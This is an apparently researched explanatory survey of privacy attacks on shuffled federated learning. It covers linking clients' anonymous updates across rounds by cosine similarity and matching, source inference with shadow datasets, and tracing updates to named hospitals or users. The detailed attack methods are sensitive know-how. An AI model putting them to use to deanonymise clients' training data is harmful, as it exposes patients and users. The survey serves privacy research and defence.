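The server may be able to learn what the target sent without identifying its message. If 1,000 clients answer a yes-or-no question and all say "yes", each message has a 1/1,000 chance of being the target's, yet the server knows the target's answer. More generally, the probability that the target sent a given value is found by taking every message with that value and adding up the probabilities that each is the target's. If 950 of the 1,000 answers are "yes" and the server cannot tell the clients apart, the probability that the target said "yes" is 95%.

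Su and colleagues count a guess as successful only if it names the right place, partly because an attacker can always name the value if everyone always sends the same one, and no shuffler could prevent that. Place is therefore the better test of the shuffler, but a client who wants to keep an answer private will care more about whether the attacker can name the value.

The server can sometimes learn a fact about the target without finding the target's update. If all three updates in the toy round had a non-zero second entry, they would reveal that A, B and C had each typed "clinic". Learning the target's exact update requires finding it, because two whole updates are hardly ever identical.

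How much the server learns about the target's value from the list depends on whether the clients' messages are independent. Su and colleagues find that if the messages are independent and all follow the same known distribution over m possible values, the server gains about (m − 1)/(2n) of information about the target's value. For a yes-or-no answer among 1,000 clients, that is only 0.0005. If the server already knew that about 95% of clients say "yes", it learns only that the count this time was, say, 947. If the clients always agree with one another but the server doesn't know on what, it learns the target's value completely from the list.

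### Alice's household

Clients who know each other often have similar data. In *Privacy Implications of Shuffling*, Meehan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2021) describe a medical survey that asks people whether they have a highly contagious disease. Each person's device sometimes flips the answer before sending it. Without a shuffler, the analyst knows who sent each answer and can look up who lives with Alice. People in her household probably share the same status, so the analyst can infer hers from the majority of their answers. If five people share the same status and each device reports the truth with probability 3/4, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 75% for Alice's answer alone. The noise's privacy guarantee still holds, because it limits only what Alice's own message reveals about her, not what her family's messages reveal.

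Shuffling the whole community's answers prevents the vote because the analyst no longer knows which answers came from the household. Shuffling can't help if the analyst already knows that everyone in the community has the same status. Meehan and colleagues point out that, in that case, no mechanism can protect Alice without making the data useless.

Shuffling everyone together also removes the differences between neighbourhoods that the survey set out to study. Meehan and colleagues therefore propose shuffling people mostly with those who live near them. They tested this on about 29,000 psychiatric patient records from Texas. Their attack used the noisy answers of 25 similar patients to try to infer how each patient paid. With noise alone, it worked reliably on 2.7 times as many patients as with local shuffling. Shuffling across the whole state gave the most protection but lost the local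 patterns.

The household is hidden only if the messages don't reveal which of them belong together. This is plausible for single yes-or-no answers but much less so for updates, since a family that shares a language, a town and interests may produce similar updates. The server could then group the family's messages by their contents.

Meehan and colleagues prove a limit on how often this kind of regrouping can succeed when each member adds noise at level ε0, but the limit weakens quickly as the group grows. An attacker trying to pick out most of a household of five among 1,000 people succeeds at most 3.6% of the time when ε0 = 0.2. When ε0 = 1, the limit is 99%, which rules out almost nothing, and without noise there is no limit.

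### What the attacker already knows

*Analyzing the Shuffle Model through the Lens of Quantitative Information Flow* (Jurado, Gonze and colleagues, 2023) compares two attackers who want to learn one person's yes-or-no value. The uninformed attacker knows nobody's value and considers every possible set of answers equally likely. The informed attacker knows everyone's value except the target's.

After shuffling without noise, the uninformed attacker's best strategy is to guess whichever answer is more common. The guess is right with probability

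1/2 + (1/2ⁿ) · C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is 75% for three people, 62% for ten and 51.3% for a thousand, so in a large crowd the attacker does little better than tossing a coin.

This result depends on the attacker's starting beliefs. If every set of answers is equally likely, a crowd of 1,000 will nearly always split close to evenly, so the more common answer says little about any one person. But real populations are often lopsided, and an attacker who sees 950 people answer "yes" can guess "yes" for each person and be right 95% of the time, even without knowing the proportion in advance. Su and colleagues use a more general uninformed attacker, who knows the distribution everyone's data come from but nobody's actual data.

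Against the informed attacker, shuffling alone hides nothing. If the attacker knows the other 999 people's answers, 400 of which are "yes", and the list contains 401 yeses, then the target said "yes". Similarly, a server that knows the other clients' data can compute their updates without their collusion and cross them off the list. If training uses random batches, the server can't compute these updates exactly, but it may still get close enough to recognise them.

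The two attackers would therefore rank the protections in opposite order. The table gives the probability of correctly guessing the value of one person among 1,000 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. In the middle column, each person tells the truth with probability 3/4, and the attacker knows who sent which answer.

| Attacker | Noise without shuffling | Shuffling without noise |
|---|---|---|
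| Uninformed | 75% | 51% |
| Informed | 75% | 100% |

Jurado and colleagues think the uninformed attacker is often more realistic, since people who use published statistics usually can't see the individual records. Differential privacy is defined against an informed attacker, so its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the other clients' data.

In federated learning with thousands of phones, the server's operator may know little about each phone beyond what is true of the whole population, but with ten hospitals, the operator may know what each one specialises in. The server also keeps every update it receives, so the operator can learn more about returning clients from round to round.

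## How updates from one client are linked across training rounds

Linking means finding that two anonymous updates came from the same client, without learning which client that is. To do this, the server only has to notice that the two updates resemble each other more than they resemble other clients' updates. It doesn't need to know in advance how the target's messages are distributed, as it does in the guessing game that Su and colleagues analyse.

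Designers of anonymous training systems have disagreed about how far anonymity prevents a client's updates from being linked across rounds. *LDP-FL* (2020), which also splits each update into single parameters, presents anonymity as a way to "decouple the gradient updates sent from the same client in each iteration". The proofs in *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) cover what an attacker can learn from packet timing and routing, but the paper warns that fingerprints in the content remain once the recipient has decrypted it.

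A fingerprint is useful for linking only if it differs between clients and stays roughly the same from round to round. A very odd update stands out in its round, but the server can't match it to updates from other rounds if the oddity never recurs.

### Why one client's updates point the same way

Many of a neural network's parameters are in linear layers. Such a layer takes an input vector x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases. The weight W_ij affects the loss L only through the output y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i, so by the chain rule

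∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j.

The derivatives ∂L/∂y_i form a vector e, called the error signal, which shows how strongly and in which direction the loss would respond to a change in each output. The gradient for the whole matrix is e xᵀ, the outer product of the error signal and the input x. Its entry in row i and column j is e_i x_j, so every row is a multiple of x.

*Fingerprint Attack* (Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, 2023) uses this fact to explain why updates can be linked. A client whose texts share a topic or writing style keeps feeding similar vectors x into the layer, and these vectors shape the gradient.

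The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For the gradients of two single examples, the sum of e_i x_j e′_i x′_j over all i and j factors into (e·e′)(x·x′), which gives

cos(e xᵀ, e′ x′ᵀ) = cos(e, e′) · cos(x, x′).

If the inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the error signals have a cosine of 0.8, the gradients have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Similar inputs therefore don't guarantee similar gradients. In the toy keyboard model, for example, if two users type only "match" but one always adds an emoji and the other never does, their gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

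An update averages many such gradients, which makes the pattern clearer. Suppose a client's gradients vary around a fixed average G because each batch holds different examples. If the gradient of one example differs from G by a squared length of s² on average, that of a batch of B examples differs by s²/B. Two updates from this client then have a cosine of about

‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + s²/B).

If s² is 100 times ‖G‖², the cosine between two updates from the same client is 0.14 for batches of 16 and 0.84 for batches of 512. For two different clients with averages G₁ and G₂ of the same length, G₁·G₂ replaces ‖G‖² in the numerator. With IID data the two averages are nearly equal, so a client's update is about as similar to other clients' updates as to its own next one, and the server can't use similarity to link them.

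An experiment with real photographs supports this account. In *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning*, Orekondy, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on Flickr users' photos. Each user's photos mostly resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. The researchers then replaced each photo with one drawn at random from all users' photos. On a dataset of 53 users, this reduced the performance of an attack that identifies senders from at least 22 times chance to about 1.5 times chance.

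### Where the pattern sits in an update

The last layer of a classifier has one set of weights for each label, so it shows fairly directly what a client's data contain. One of the 53 Flickr users took many pictures with ties, televisions and laptops, and the weights for those labels changed most in updates from each of two separate collections of that user's photos. Orekondy and colleagues found some identifying information in every layer they tried. The final layer was the most revealing in this image classifier, but in a next-word prediction model it was the LSTM layer, which processes words in sequence, and in a review-rating model it was the embedding layer.

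An embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. As in the toy model, only the rows for words in the batch get a non-zero gradient, so a client who keeps using the same unusual words will keep changing the same rows. Some models, such as GPT-2, also use this table to score possible next words. Every row then gets some gradient, so the server has to look at the sizes of the entries instead of which rows are non-zero.

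Local training settings could also make a client's updates recognizable. A client that makes more passes over its data or takes larger steps will usually send longer updates. Cosine similarity ignores length, and Xu and colleagues gave all their clients the same step size, so their results don't show how much such differences would help link updates. A malicious server can also make clients' updates distinguishable by sending them different models, because each update depends on the model it started from.

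### Matching the updates of two rounds

In the toy example, the second round starts from the model (0.64, 0.44). If the three clients train on the same messages as before, A sends (0.144, 0), B sends (0, −0.176) and C sends (0.072, −0.088). All three updates are shorter than in the first round because the model has improved, but their directions have hardly changed. The table gives the cosines between the first-round and second-round updates.

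| | A, round 2 | B, round 2 | C, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, round 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B, round 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| C, round 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.995 |

The server doesn't have the letters, because the shuffler has mixed up both the rows and the columns. The server can still look for the pairing with the highest total similarity. The correct pairing totals 2.995, and the next best, which swaps B and C, totals 2.48.

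Xu and colleagues do the same with a language model. Their honest-but-curious server records every update. For two neighbouring rounds with K clients each, it works through these steps:

1. It takes the gradients of some of the linear layers, joins them into one vector per update and scales each vector to length 1.
2. It fills a K × K table with the distances between old and new updates, where the distance is 1 minus the cosine.
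3. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, does this without trying all K! pairings.
4. It repeats this for the next pair of rounds and joins the pairs into chains.

After ten rounds the server has K chains of ten updates, and each chain should belong to one client. The one-to-one rule helps when two old updates both look most like the same new one, because only one of them can be matched to it. Because the server compares neighbouring rounds, the model changes little between the two updates. The server doesn't need a sample of anyone's data or any updates with known senders, and it has to store updates from only two rounds at a time.

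Xu and colleagues compare this with two ordinary clustering methods, which sort the updates from all rounds at once into groups of similar vectors. K-means groups vectors around central points. Spectral clustering uses the similarities between all pairs of updates to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before grouping them.

### Results on newsgroups and dialogues

Xu and colleagues used a small, four-layer version of GPT-2 that they had already trained on Wikipedia text. In one experiment, 20 clients each held 512 training texts from a single internet newsgroup. In the other, 70 clients each held 256 utterances by a single speaker from a collection of dialogues. All clients took part in each of the ten rounds.

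The main score is purity, which is the number of updates from the most common client in each group, summed over all groups and divided by the total number of updates. Perfect linking gives 1. Random linking gives 0.206 for 20 clients, because ten updates drawn at random will usually include two from the same client.

| Data | Clients | Chance | Spectral clustering | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
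| Newsgroups | 3 | 0.458 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | 10 | 0.260 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 0.206 | 0.245 | 1.000 |
| Dialogues | 3 | 0.458 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Dialogues | 20 | 0.206 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Dialogues | 70 | 0.148 | 0.449 | 0.497 |

On the newsgroups data, the matching linked all 200 updates correctly. K-means scored 0.100 with 20 clients, which is below chance. A score this low can happen when a method puts nearly all the updates in one group.

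The purity score of 0.497 for the 70 speakers reflects fairly accurate matching, because a chain that is matched to the wrong speaker usually stays with that speaker, even if every later match is right. If each match has the same chance of being correct, a purity of 0.5 over ten rounds requires that chance to be about two-thirds, whereas a random match would be right one time in 70. On the same assumption, only about 3% of the chains would follow one speaker through all ten rounds, so the server could rely on short chains much more than on long ones.

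The server's choice of layer made little difference. On 20 dialogue speakers, purity was between 0.490 and 0.535 for each of the four layers. A server can therefore save storage by keeping only a small part of each update.

### A model that hardly moves

These results depend heavily on how fast the model changes. The server multiplies the average update by a learning rate before adding it to the model. This rate was 1 in the toy round, but Xu and colleagues used one millionth for the newsgroups and one ten-millionth for the dialogues. The model's movement also depends on how large the updates are, but over ten rounds at these rates, clients probably received nearly the same model each time.

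| Server's learning rate | Newsgroups, 20 clients | Dialogues, 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 0.530 | not reported |
| 1e-5 | 0.840 | 0.330 |
| 1e-6 | 1.000 | 0.295 |
| 1e-7 | not reported | 0.500 |

The reason is that both factors of the outer product change during training. Except in the first layer, x is the earlier layers' output, so it changes when their weights change. The error signal changes because the model learns some things faster than others. Even in the toy example, C's cosine with itself falls slightly below 1 because the model improved more on "match" than on "clinic". Xu and colleagues also found that linking generally became harder as they increased the number of rounds from 4 to 16, although the newsgroup matching stayed perfect.

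For both datasets, the main results use the lowest learning rate in the table, where the attack works best. At the higher rates, purity is still above the chance level of 0.206, but only slightly on the dialogues. Xu and colleagues point out that training often lowers the learning rate towards the end, so the risk could rise late in a run. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the attack works while the model is still learning quickly.

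A second doubt is whether each client trained on the same 512 texts in every round. It may have, because the paper counts its rounds as epochs, a word that normally means full passes over a dataset. The server would then have had to recognise the same texts again, which is easier than recognising new texts on the same topic. The perfect score makes this more likely, because the 20 newsgroups include one on PC hardware and one on Mac hardware, whose similar posts would be harder to tell apart if they were new each round. Reusing the same texts would make the test realistic for a hospital that trains on a fixed set of records, but less so for a phone, whose data change as its owner types.

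The clients also trained without momentum, a common technique that blends earlier gradients into each new step. Xu and colleagues warn that momentum would cause false matches unless the attacker allowed for it.

The photo experiments favour the attacker on both main points. Orekondy and colleagues used ordinary federated averaging, in which the server adds the whole average to the model, and they gave each user's known and anonymous devices separate photos. Their naming attack worked about equally well on updates from any stage of a 200-round run. However, the attack was trained on labelled examples, which a server that only links updates does not have.

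### Clients that skip rounds

One-to-one matching assumes that the same clients take part in both rounds. This is fair for ten hospitals but fails when the server samples clients each round. If it picks 20 of 200 clients at random each time, two consecutive rounds share only two clients on average. The algorithm would still pair all 20 updates and get about 18 pairs wrong.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest clustering instead, which doesn't require the same clients in every round. In their tests, spectral clustering reached only 0.245 on the 20 newsgroup clients, barely above chance, but 0.449 on the 70 speakers, so it is hard to predict when it would work. Every client took part in every round of these tests, so clustering was never tested with clients missing from some rounds.

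*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) later tested partial participation. It simulated 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds, so each client appeared about five times. Three of the four datasets recorded electricity use, and the fourth contained small photographs. The server compared each update with all the others from a fixed window of rounds and linked it to the one with the highest cosine similarity. Without noise or shuffling, nearly all of these links were correct.

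This is strong evidence that sampling alone doesn't prevent linking, but linking may work less well in practice, for two reasons. In this closed-world experiment, the server looked for matches within a known set of updates and didn't have to decide that a client was new. Riya and colleagues also report no noise-free result with a shuffler. Reordering whole updates can't change their cosines, so accuracy should stay the same. Yet shuffling lowered accuracy somewhat in their tests with noise, which suggests that the server without a shuffler had some advantage besides the content of the updates.

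When the clients are phones, the main difficulty is deciding whether an update from one round has any match in another. If the server picks 1,000 of a million phones at random for each round, two rounds have one phone in common on average, but there are a million possible pairs of updates. A test that wrongly links one pair in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false links for that one true link.

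### Earlier attacks on anonymous updates

Xu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to propose a fingerprinting attack against the shuffler in federated learning, but the general idea is at least five years older. The first version of the Flickr study, *Understanding and Controlling User Linkability in Decentralized Learning*, showed in May 2018 that updates are characteristic of the users who send them. It also claimed to be the first study of linkability in this setting.

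The 2020 version is even closer to the later attack. It assumes that the server receives updates without identifiers, lists a trusted shuffler among the possible protections, and has only 10% of the devices take part in each round. One of its attacks tries to determine whether two updates came from the same user. A neural network with two identical branches turns each update into 128 numbers, and a final layer uses the differences between the two sets of numbers to estimate the probability that both updates came from the same user. Because the network compares one pair at a time, the attack doesn't need the same clients to take part in every round.

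The network must be trained on updates whose senders are known, but those updates can come from people other than the targets. When none of the users in the test had appeared in the attacker's data, the network did 1.5 times as well as chance on the 53 Flickr users and 1.8 times as well on a larger set of 327. These results are weaker than a purity of 1, but they come from real people's photo collections, where nobody had assigned each client a single topic.

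Another line of work began with updates whose senders the server knew. In that setting, *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed how a server could reconstruct a particular client's data from that client's updates. *Analyzing User-Level Privacy Attack Against Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020), by largely the same team, turned to anonymous updates and added a preliminary step in which the server links the updates before reconstructing any data.

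So the claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. Xu and colleagues seem to have added an attack on complete shuffled rounds that works without any labelled updates, so any server that stores what it receives can try it.

### What a linked series gives the server

At its simplest, linking a client's updates lets the server combine facts from different rounds. Xu and colleagues give the example of a name, a home address and a phone number that appear in different batches of a client's text. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues relied on anonymity to prevent this.

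Linked updates also let the server repeat a test that is too unreliable to trust once. Suppose the server can tell from one update whether a client's data contain a certain record, with 60% accuracy. If the errors in different rounds are independent, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time over 25 linked updates and about 98% over 101. In practice, some errors will recur in every round, for instance because the client holds a very similar record, so the vote will improve accuracy less. *FedMIA* (2025) uses this principle for membership inference, combining the updates of all clients over many rounds, and outperforms earlier attacks. A shuffler would hide which updates belong to the target client, and linking would recover that information.

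Averaging linked updates similarly makes the fingerprint clearer. If the model changes little, the average of ten linked updates is about as clear as a single update computed from ten times as many examples. In the earlier example with batches of 16, the expected cosine rises from 0.14 between two single updates to 0.62 between two such averages. The server can start with faint similarities and end up with a much sharper picture of each client, if it linked the updates correctly. A chain with a purity of 0.5 mixes the data of several people, and a profile built from it would assign some facts to the wrong person.

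*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) shows that even a server that receives only sums of updates can separate out individual users' updates, using repeated sums and device statistics that indicate how often users took part.

Linking can also undermine the privacy guarantee calculated from the noise added to updates. *LDP-FL* argues that a client's total privacy loss, measured by ε, does not accumulate over rounds because the server cannot tell which updates come from the same client. If the server can link 100 updates that each have a guarantee of ε, the simplest bound on their combined privacy loss is 100ε.

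The attack by Wang and colleagues shows how much a server can learn from a long series of one client's updates. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The server doesn't have the victim's data to train the discriminator on, but in every round the victim trains the shared model on those data and sends back the change. The server therefore gives the discriminator nearly the same structure as the shared model and uses the updates to train it.

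The discriminator judges whether a sample is real, which category it belongs to, and whether it comes from the victim or another client. For the last judgment, the server needs examples of each client's data, so it searches for artificial inputs that would have produced the updates it received. The generator then learns to produce samples that pass all three tests. In the passive version of the attack, the server does nothing the clients could notice. In the active version, it keeps a separate copy of the model for the victim so other clients' updates don't dilute the victim's.

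Wang and colleagues recovered handwritten digits and faces that belonged to a chosen client. Their attack relies on the server identifying the victim's update in every round, which a shuffler is supposed to prevent. But the server could instead use a chain of updates correctly linked across rounds, without knowing at the start which client sent them. If the attack then recovers a recognisable face, the server may be able to identify the client.

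## How an anonymous update is traced to a known client

Linking groups a client's updates under a pseudonym. The server may learn that one client sent ten of its stored updates and has mostly lung scans, but still not know which hospital that client is. Naming means finding which known client sent an anonymous update, and it requires information from outside the shuffled list that is already tied to the client's name. In the toy round, anyone can see that (0.2, 0) came from somebody who writes about matches, but tracing it to A requires knowing that A is the football fan.

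### Which client holds a record

Much of the recent work on identifying clients grew out of source inference attacks, in which the attacker already knows that a record is in the training data and tries to find which client holds it. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) introduced the attack, and *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) developed it further.

One example is a group of hospitals that train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Membership inference can reveal that a person has had a test. If the attacker also learns that the record came from a hospital in a high-risk region, the person may face discrimination. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) gives a more worrying case. If hospital A specialises in cancer, an attacker who traces a patient's record to A can be fairly sure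 that the patient has cancer.

Without a shuffler, the server can simply add each client's update to the model it sent out to get that client's trained model. It then computes each trained model's loss on the record and names the client whose model has the smallest loss. The table shows this calculation for the toy round, where the starting model was (0.5, 0.5).

| Update | Sender | Loss on "match", emoji | Loss on "clinic", no emoji | Average |
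|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | A | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| (0, −0.2) | B | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | C | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The server attributes a "match" message with an emoji to A and a "clinic" message without one to B. C has messages of both kinds, so the server attributes all of them to the wrong client. The attack finds the client whose data are most like the record, and that client is often, but not always, the record's owner.

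Hu and colleagues justify the rule with Bayes' theorem. Let λ be the probability that client k owns the record z before the server looks at any model, which is 1/K for K clients. For a given set of other records, the probability after looking at k's model θ_k is

σ( [ℓ₀(z) − ℓ(θ_k, z)] / γ + ln(λ/(1 − λ)) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here ℓ(θ_k, z) is the loss of k's model on the record, ℓ₀(z) is the typical loss of models trained without the record, and γ measures the randomness in training. If k's loss equals the typical loss, the first term is zero and the probability stays at λ. With ten clients, the probability rises from 10% to 50% when k's loss is 2.2γ below the typical loss, and to 90% when it is 4.4γ below. The formula assumes that the probability that training produces a given model falls exponentially with the model's total loss, which is at best a rough description of how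 neural networks learn.

In experiments by Athanasiou and colleagues, the attack was correct up to 67.1% of the time when clients sent model parameters, compared with 10% for guessing. It also works when clients send gradients, since the server can use them to take the training step itself. In a variant of federated learning called FedMD, clients send only their models' predictions on a public dataset. The server can train an imitation of each client's model on those predictions and measure each imitation's loss instead. In the experiments, FedMD lowered the attack's success rate only slightly.

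Hu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overfitting, which they trace mainly to non-IID data. If overfitting to individual records were the main cause, the standard remedies should help. Athanasiou and colleagues tried three of them (random cropping, dropout and weight decay) at 18 settings on two picture datasets, and the success rate never fell. On one dataset, it rose from 52% to 62% under one weight-decay setting. Differences between the clients' datasets therefore seem to matter more than memorised records, and a server can also use those differences to identify which client sent an update.

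### Scoring shuffled updates on a shadow dataset

After a shuffle, the server can still find the update with the smallest loss on a patient's record, but it only learns that the record belongs to the sender of, say, the seventh update, not which hospital that is. Athanasiou and colleagues let the server identify the hospital by giving it a shadow dataset, a small sample that resembles the target client's data but shares no records with it. Their example attacker is a pharmaceutical company that knows some of its patients were treated at the target hospital.

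The server turns every shuffled update into a model, measures each model's accuracy on the shadow dataset, and assigns the most accurate one to the target. It can then run source inference as if there were no shuffler. This takes little computation, since ten updates and 250 shadow pictures require 2,500 predictions.

Suppose the server in the toy round knows two of C's old messages, one of each kind. The last column of the table gives each model's average loss on them, and C's is slightly lower than the others. So the server can find C's update by using both messages together, even though it would attribute each message alone to someone else.

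Athanasiou and colleagues ran their experiments with ten clients, each making ten passes over its data per round. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The shadow dataset was 5% the size of the target's training data. Training used momentum and an ordinary step size of 0.01, so this attack doesn't depend on the model barely changing during training, whereas the best linking results of Xu and colleagues did.

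To make the clients differ, the experimenters drew each client's share of the data from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole at random. A larger value of its parameter α makes the shares more even. The usual version of this method splits each class of picture separately. With ten clients, the chance that two pictures of the same class belong to the same client is then (α + 1)/(10α + 1). That is 55% at α = 0.1, 18% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 10, compared with 10% for a perfectly even split.

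At α = 0.1, the most uneven data split tested, source inference on shuffled CIFAR-100 updates succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with 77% without the shuffler and 10% for random guessing. Shuffling whole updates therefore gave these clients essentially no protection. The shuffler helped a little on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 45% of the time in one set of runs, compared with 52% without it. On a synthetic table of records, the success rate was 39% with the shuffler and 46% without it.

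These percentages combine two steps, finding the target's update and then attributing the record correctly. The second step often fails even without a shuffler, so the server probably finds the right update more often than the percentages suggest. If every wrongly traced update led to a wrong answer about the record, the server would have found the right update about 87% of the time on CIFAR-10.

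The attack works best when α is small and becomes less reliable as the clients' data become more alike. The tests covered values from 0.1 to 1, and even at α = 1 the clients' data differ widely. When ten clients split a class at random at that level, the largest share averages 29% of the pictures and the smallest 1%. The results therefore provide little evidence about clients whose data are nearly IID.

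Athanasiou and colleagues always report the success rate for the best round of each run, which favors the attacker because a real server would not know which round that was. They note, however, that source inference tends to work better in early rounds, so a server could reasonably concentrate on those.

### Smaller and poorer samples

A 5% sample is generous. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of ten clients holds about 5,000 and the attacker has about 250 that resemble the target's. Athanasiou and colleagues also tested smaller samples and distorted ones, again with ten clients and α = 0.1.

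| Shadow dataset | Source inference succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% of the target's data | 45% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 21% |
| 5%, pictures rotated by 30° | 41% |
| 5%, mirrored left to right | 32% |
| 5%, upside down | 26% |
| 5%, colours slightly changed | 32% |
| 5%, colours moderately changed | 22% |
| 5%, colours strongly changed | 18% |

With only about 25 pictures, the attack still does twice as well as guessing, but most of its answers are wrong. Part of the drop may come from scoring models by accuracy, which can change only in steps of four percentage points on 25 pictures. Several models will often tie, and the published algorithm keeps whichever comes first in the list. An attacker who also compared the models' loss could break some of these ties and probably do better with the same 25 pictures. In the toy round, A's and C's models both predict an emoji for "match" if a score above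 0.5 counts as a yes, but A's model has the lower loss.

The tests with distorted data cover a server that has bad copies of the right kind of data. The pharmaceutical company would instead have good data about an unrepresentative group. If all the patients it knows at a general hospital have the same rare disease, the model that does best on them may come from another hospital that specialises in that disease. None of the tests covers this case, which may be more common in practice.

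The success of source inference also depends on the number of clients. Without a shuffler, it fell from 77% to 26% on CIFAR-100 and from 45% to 10% on MNIST when the number of clients increased from 10 to 50. Random guessing among 50 clients would be right 2% of the time. When only a fifth of the 50 clients took part in each round, the rates rose back to more than 70% and 44%. Athanasiou and colleagues conclude that the attack extends to larger groups if the server samples clients.

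However, if ten of 50 clients take part in a round, the owners of most records are absent, and no attack on that round alone can trace those records correctly. Rates this high are therefore possible only if they exclude such records or are based on several rounds. The shadow-dataset attack has the same weakness because it always assigns an update to the target, even in a round the target missed.

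### One earlier update with a known sender

A server that has no sample of the target's data may still have one of the target's old updates. *UnlinkableDFL* tests how much an old update helps an attacker in a decentralised system with no server. Clients send their models to one another in encrypted fragments, relay one another's traffic, and average what they receive. An attacker who watched the traffic identified the right sender 8% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

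In the content test, the attacker is instead a curious recipient that takes part in training and decrypts the fragments addressed to it, as it must to use them. It also has a full update from the first round as a reference. From the second round on, it subtracts each fragment from its own model and compares the differences by cosine distance. It first groups the fragments that seem to come from the same sender (linking), then assigns each group to a known client (naming).

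When clients sent full updates and their data differed strongly (α of 1 or less), the recipient identified the sender correctly 95% to 99% of the time. At α = 10, where the data were nearly uniform, accuracy fell to about 44%. No guessing rate is stated for this test, but in the framework's standard network of 32 clients, each client can receive fragments from 12 others. A random guess among those 12 would be right about 8% of the time, so 44% is still a serious leak.

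Sending less of each update made naming much harder and linking somewhat harder. At α = 0.1, when clients sent a tenth of their fragments in each round, naming fell from 97% to 52% and linking from 96% to 78%. The larger drop in naming is consistent with its extra step of matching the group to a reference from the first round.

These numbers may be too high for ordinary federated learning with a central server. There, all clients in a round start from the same model, so their updates differ because of their data and the way they train. In a decentralised system, each client starts from its own model, which reflects what it received earlier, so a fragment may reveal its sender partly through that starting model. A server receiving shuffled updates would not have that clue, and nobody has yet run the same test in that setting.

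Using a reference update requires the least outside knowledge, because linking can extend one identification to a client's updates from many rounds. Suppose a hospital took part in a trial round before the shuffler was in place, or a software fault once sent its update directly to the server. If the server can link that update to a later chain, it can attach the hospital's name to every update in the chain. A wrong link also spreads the name to another hospital's updates.

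### Data collected about users beforehand

The server can also use data about many possible senders to learn what their updates look like. Orekondy and colleagues did this with Flickr users. They trained a classifier on updates labelled with users' names, and it matched anonymous updates to users far better than chance.

A server can create labelled updates itself. If it has some of a user's public photos, it can train the current model on them the same way the user's phone would, then label the resulting update with the user's name. It can repeat this for every user whose photos it can find.

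The shadow-dataset attack uses similar knowledge more directly. It tests which update most improves the model on the target's shadow dataset, and needs no classifier or data about other clients. The classifier takes more preparation, but it can learn which features of an update distinguish one user from the rest, which accuracy on a shadow dataset does not show. A client with plenty of varied data may send an update that improves the model for everyone, making it the best match for several targets. A server with shadow data for all ten hospitals could reduce this problem by requiring a one-to-one assignment, as Xu and colleagues did for linking.

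The Flickr result is the best evidence that an attacker can trace anonymous updates to known clients when the data has not been artificially split among them. It is also the oldest of these results, and the attacker knew a good deal about the people it was trying to identify.

### When a server would know enough

All of these attacks can be criticized for assuming too much. An attacker who has a sample of a hospital's records, or one of its earlier updates, has already breached the hospital's privacy to some extent. Athanasiou and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that the standard shuffle model is enough to stop source inference if the server has no other information, because the server then can't connect any update with its owner. But they argue that assuming the server has no other information is itself a strong assumption.

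The reply is convincing for hospitals because the server's operator usually knows who they are and what each one treats. If a hospital has released a dataset for research, the operator can use it as a shadow dataset for that hospital. The operator may also do business with the hospitals, like the pharmaceutical company in the example.

The picture experiments suggest that the server may need even less. All the pictures come from one collection, so the clients differ only in how many of each class they hold. Any public pictures mixed in the same proportions would work about as well as a sample of the target's own, so the server needs to know only roughly what the target specialises in. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping, so public data would be a poorer substitute there, but those differences also make each hospital's updates easier to recognise.

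To determine which of ten hospitals any given record came from, the server must link every update to a hospital, so it needs some knowledge of nearly all the hospitals. If the server is interested in only one hospital, it needs a sample from that hospital alone. It can then determine whether a record came from there, which is what matters most to a patient of that hospital.

For phones, the assumption is much harder to meet. The server would need a sample of one person's typing or photos, and that person's phone would have to be in the round. If the server picks 1,000 of a million phones each round, a given phone takes part in about one round in a thousand. In the rest, the attack would wrongly attribute a stranger's update to that person. A company that runs the keyboard as well as the user's email or photo storage could have such a sample, but it would then already hold much of what it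 could learn from the update.

Many servers choose the clients for each round, so they know who took part even if a shuffler hides who sent which update. If such a server can also link updates from the same client across rounds, the lists of participants can be enough to identify that client. Suppose the server picks 20 of 200 clients at random in each round, as in the simulation by Riya and colleagues, and has correctly linked three updates from different rounds. The sender took part in all three rounds. Each other client had a 19/199 chance of being in any given one of them, so on average only 0.17 of the 199 others were in all three. With five linked updates, that average falls below 0.002, and the server can identify the sender without having seen any of its data.

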